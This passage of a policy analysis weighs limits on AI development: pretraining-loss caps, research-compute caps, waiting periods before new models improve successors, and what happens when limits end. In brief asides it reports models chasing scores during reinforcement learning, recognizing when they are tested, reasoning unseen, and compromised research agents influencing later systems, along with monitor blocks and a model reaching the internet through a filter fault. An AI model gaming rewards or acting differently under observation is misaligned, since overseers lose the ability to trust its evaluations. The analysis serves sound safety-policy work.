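A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The same effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI. If AECI points are about the same size as public ECI points, getting the same gain by enlarging the training run would take roughly 30 to 280 times the compute. So a limit on loss could miss large gains in capability.

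Pachocki had already listed this weakness. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training brings them out. GPT-4's base model, from 2023, could already reason productively in steps, and later training developed that ability into the modern reasoning models. This may well be right, but it makes a limit hard to set. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below 0.90, they could still have trained a model as capable as o3. To prevent that, they would have needed to leave a margin for the abilities later training might bring out, and nobody knew how large the margin should be.

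The evidence that lower loss causes new abilities is also mixed. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all the progress came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and the breakthroughs in mathematics came in the same period, but so did many other improvements. Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

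Kaplan and Pachocki also disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models behaved slightly better, with misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which could account for some of the improvement. He also partly accepts Pachocki's worry that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

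Developers can probably solve the practical problem of comparing losses across laboratories. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Otherwise, they would need test data that no developer had trained on and would have to adjust for token length. For example, a model with a loss of 0.80 per token on four-byte tokens predicts text as well as one with a loss of 1.00 on five-byte tokens, since both have a loss of 0.20 per byte.

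Cheating is harder to prevent. Once a limit exists, developers have a reason to keep their measured loss high. If the test consisted of code, for example, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach programming later through reinforcement learning.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability scores such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the laboratories. A capability score covers all stages of training, but a developer learns it only after training the model, whereas scaling laws predict loss before a run begins. The two measures would therefore work better together, with predicted loss used to decide whether a run may start and capability tests used to decide what the developer may do with the resulting model. Neither company has proposed a specific limit for either measure. Pachocki gave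 no initial figure or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

### Research compute

Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic provides the best argument for limiting research compute. If AI produces more ideas worth testing, a laboratory gets the full benefit only if it also gives its researchers more chips. Limiting those chips would then slow progress even while the AI kept improving.

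However, a limit on experiments alone would be easy to offset. Suppose software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, and AI agents do all the research. To make the fastest progress, a laboratory would use 55% of its chips to run agents and 45% for experiments. If a regulator halves the compute for experiments, the laboratory can move the spare chips to its agents, and progress slows by only 12%. If the regulator halves the total, progress slows by half. A cap therefore has to cover internal inference as well as experiments. The difference between the two limits would be smaller today, because people still do much of the research and their work doesn't run on chips.

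A laboratory under such a cap would try to get more from each chip by stopping bad experiments early, running smaller tests and making its agents use less compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed AI workload already falls about fourfold a year, so a fixed cap would allow more research every year. The cap also needs a boundary between research and serving customers. Otherwise a laboratory could have a partner company do research through its public product and count that work as serving customers.

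A limit would need to exempt safety research, which uses the same chips as other AI research. Anthropic devoted 6% of its research and development compute to safety in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If a cap halved everything else, that share would rise to about 11% even if safety research used no more compute than before. But many experiments advance both safety and capabilities, so someone would have to decide which ones are exempt. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful as a researcher.

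No outsider could enforce this kind of cap now, because a chip that runs an internal agent looks much like one that serves a customer. The software that assigns jobs to chips does record the difference. Sarma and colleagues found that laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much their models improve because of AI's ideas, or how much compute AI-directed experiments use.

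Anthropic's figures from September 2026 are a start. They cover the safety share, how much research Claude leads and how the company monitors its agents. The agents made more than a billion decisions, and automated monitors blocked one in 47,000 of them, or over 20,000. The company evidently keeps detailed records of what its agents do, and an auditor would need such records to separate permitted from restricted research. But one week is too short to establish a trend, and the safety share doesn't show how Anthropic divided the other 94% among final training runs, experiments and agents.

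A useful report would give the chip-hours for each of those uses every month, not just percentages. With a year or two of such data, outsiders could test Tadepalli's guess that Anthropic's experiment compute grew along with its AI labour. They could also estimate the strength of the feedback loop from the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

### Waiting before new models build their successors

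Developers can also delay self-improvement directly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. the-geek.ru's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that Anthropic wants better protection against theft of the model's weights and better control of its behaviour, and will wait longer if it doesn't have them by January. No particular incident led to the decision.

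The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecasts, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An effect this small is plausible because research continues during the delay. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 30% more effective compute. The model arrives later but is also better, so the laboratory falls behind its trend only briefly. Other laboratories don't have to wait.

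Anthropic's other measure applies to finished models. As an experiment, it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training, though safety research is exempt. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new model is used to improve the next one, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, describes Amodei's proposals for legislation as a minimum with five central elements.

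Researchers can keep using the old model while they wait for the new one, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is at research. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model, researchers who wait *d* days lose *d*(1 − 1/*s*) days of work at the new pace.

| Research pace with the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old pace | 2 | 15 |
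| 2 times | 7 | 45 |
| 10 times | 13 | 81 |

A wait therefore slows research little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it most when each new model greatly speeds up the work. It also sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. Even if training and research took no time, there could be at most about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. Since months of training currently separate one major model from the next, the shorter wait would matter only if rounds became much faster.

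The rule would not cover gains from better use of older models. It would also need to define a new model, because otherwise a laboratory could update an existing one every week and never trigger the wait. Only people with access to the laboratory's internal records could check compliance.

The main benefit of a wait may be that it gives testers time to look for problems in a new model, rather than that it slows research. Research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could subtly influence later systems. Even two weeks of testing before the new model gets that access could help, although the delay would barely slow progress.

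A company that pauses alone can also become less competitive. On 20 September, a fault in the network filters allowed an OpenAI model to connect to the internet during training. According to Infobae, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and later said that the pause had made it less competitive. Agreements between companies carry legal risk. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind called for a slower pace that month, four paying subscribers sued the companies, accusing them of agreeing to hold back improvements to their products. A law that applied to every developer would avoid both problems within one country.

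### How far would slower growth in compute delay AI?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the largest estimate of the effect. Its model assumes that software improves because developers have more and more compute to work with. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, so under that assumption the growth of the horizon must be proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows more slowly in later years, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than the old trend would suggest.

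A simple example shows why the delay is so long. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year. Going from 8 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or 31 months. If compute only doubles each year, it grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the horizon takes 14 months and the same increase takes 61 months.

The horizon has grown faster since that study, so its dates are probably too late. The study's central assumption also rules out self-sustaining acceleration. If AI agents can improve software without more hardware, slower growth in compute delays progress by much less.

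*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. If none of that depended on growing compute, progress would continue at roughly 60% to 80% of its old pace after a freeze on the size of training runs. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, by contrast, a freeze on all compute would eventually stop progress.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, and it depends on what the limit covers. A laboratory would lose little of its software progress if it couldn't enlarge its final training runs but could keep adding chips for experiments. It would lose more if it couldn't add chips for either, though nobody knows how much. This is a strong reason to include research compute in any limit meant to last for years.

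### Erosion

Better software lets developers do more under a fixed cap. At the slopes given earlier, tripling training efficiency every year would add 4 to 7 ECI points a year, compared with the frontier's recent gain of 14 points a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate for the whole training process, the gain would be 9 to 15 points a year, and the cap might barely slow progress.

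A regulator could lower the cap to keep up, but the rule would then cover more companies, and hidden projects would need fewer chips to exceed the cap. backslashN sees this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some plans even call for publishing all advances in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concludes that a pause under such a plan couldn't last as long as its designers hoped.

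Nesov is less worried. He supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then are three times as efficient. Training an equally capable model would still take 10^26 operations, or about 80 days on 36,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A project that size would be hard to hide. But after two more years of progress at the same pace, 4,000 chips would be enough.

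How fast a cap erodes also depends on what it limits. A cap on research compute slows the discovery of better algorithms, so any accompanying cap on run size erodes more slowly. A limit on loss erodes through reinforcement learning and better use of finished models, but not through better pretraining, because a more efficient run reaches the same limit with less compute.

### What happens when a limit ends

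While a limit is in force, laboratories can keep buying chips and looking for better methods. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised this objection to limits on pretraining. When the limit ends, a developer could use all the chips and methods it had accumulated in a single training run.

Suppose a limit lasts two years, while the chips available for a run multiply by 2.5 each year and training efficiency triples.

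| What stays fixed for two years | Growth in effective compute in that time | Jump when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest run | 9 times | 6 times |
| Pretraining loss | None | 56 times |

Under a cap on run size, developers use better algorithms as they find them, so only the extra chips are left unused when the cap ends. Under a limit on loss, they can't use better algorithms or extra chips to pretrain a stronger model, so both are left unused. The limit that weakens least over time therefore leads to the largest jump when it ends. By the earlier slopes, a 6-fold jump is worth 7 to 12 ECI points. A 56-fold jump is worth 16 to 26 points, or one to two years of recent progress in one model.

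Even after the jump, developers would be no further ahead than without a limit. The danger is that they would skip the models in between, and so miss the chance to find problems while the systems were weaker. But they would also have had two extra years to improve their safety methods. The jump would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't use them for training, or if a cap on research compute had slowed the search for better algorithms.

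Raising a limit in steps would avoid most of the problem, as long as developers tested a model at each step before moving to the next. Pachocki wants successive limits, and OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November that limits should rise as safety improves. Someone would have to judge when safety had improved enough, but Infobae notes that the leaders' proposal doesn't specify a number, a deadline or an arbiter.
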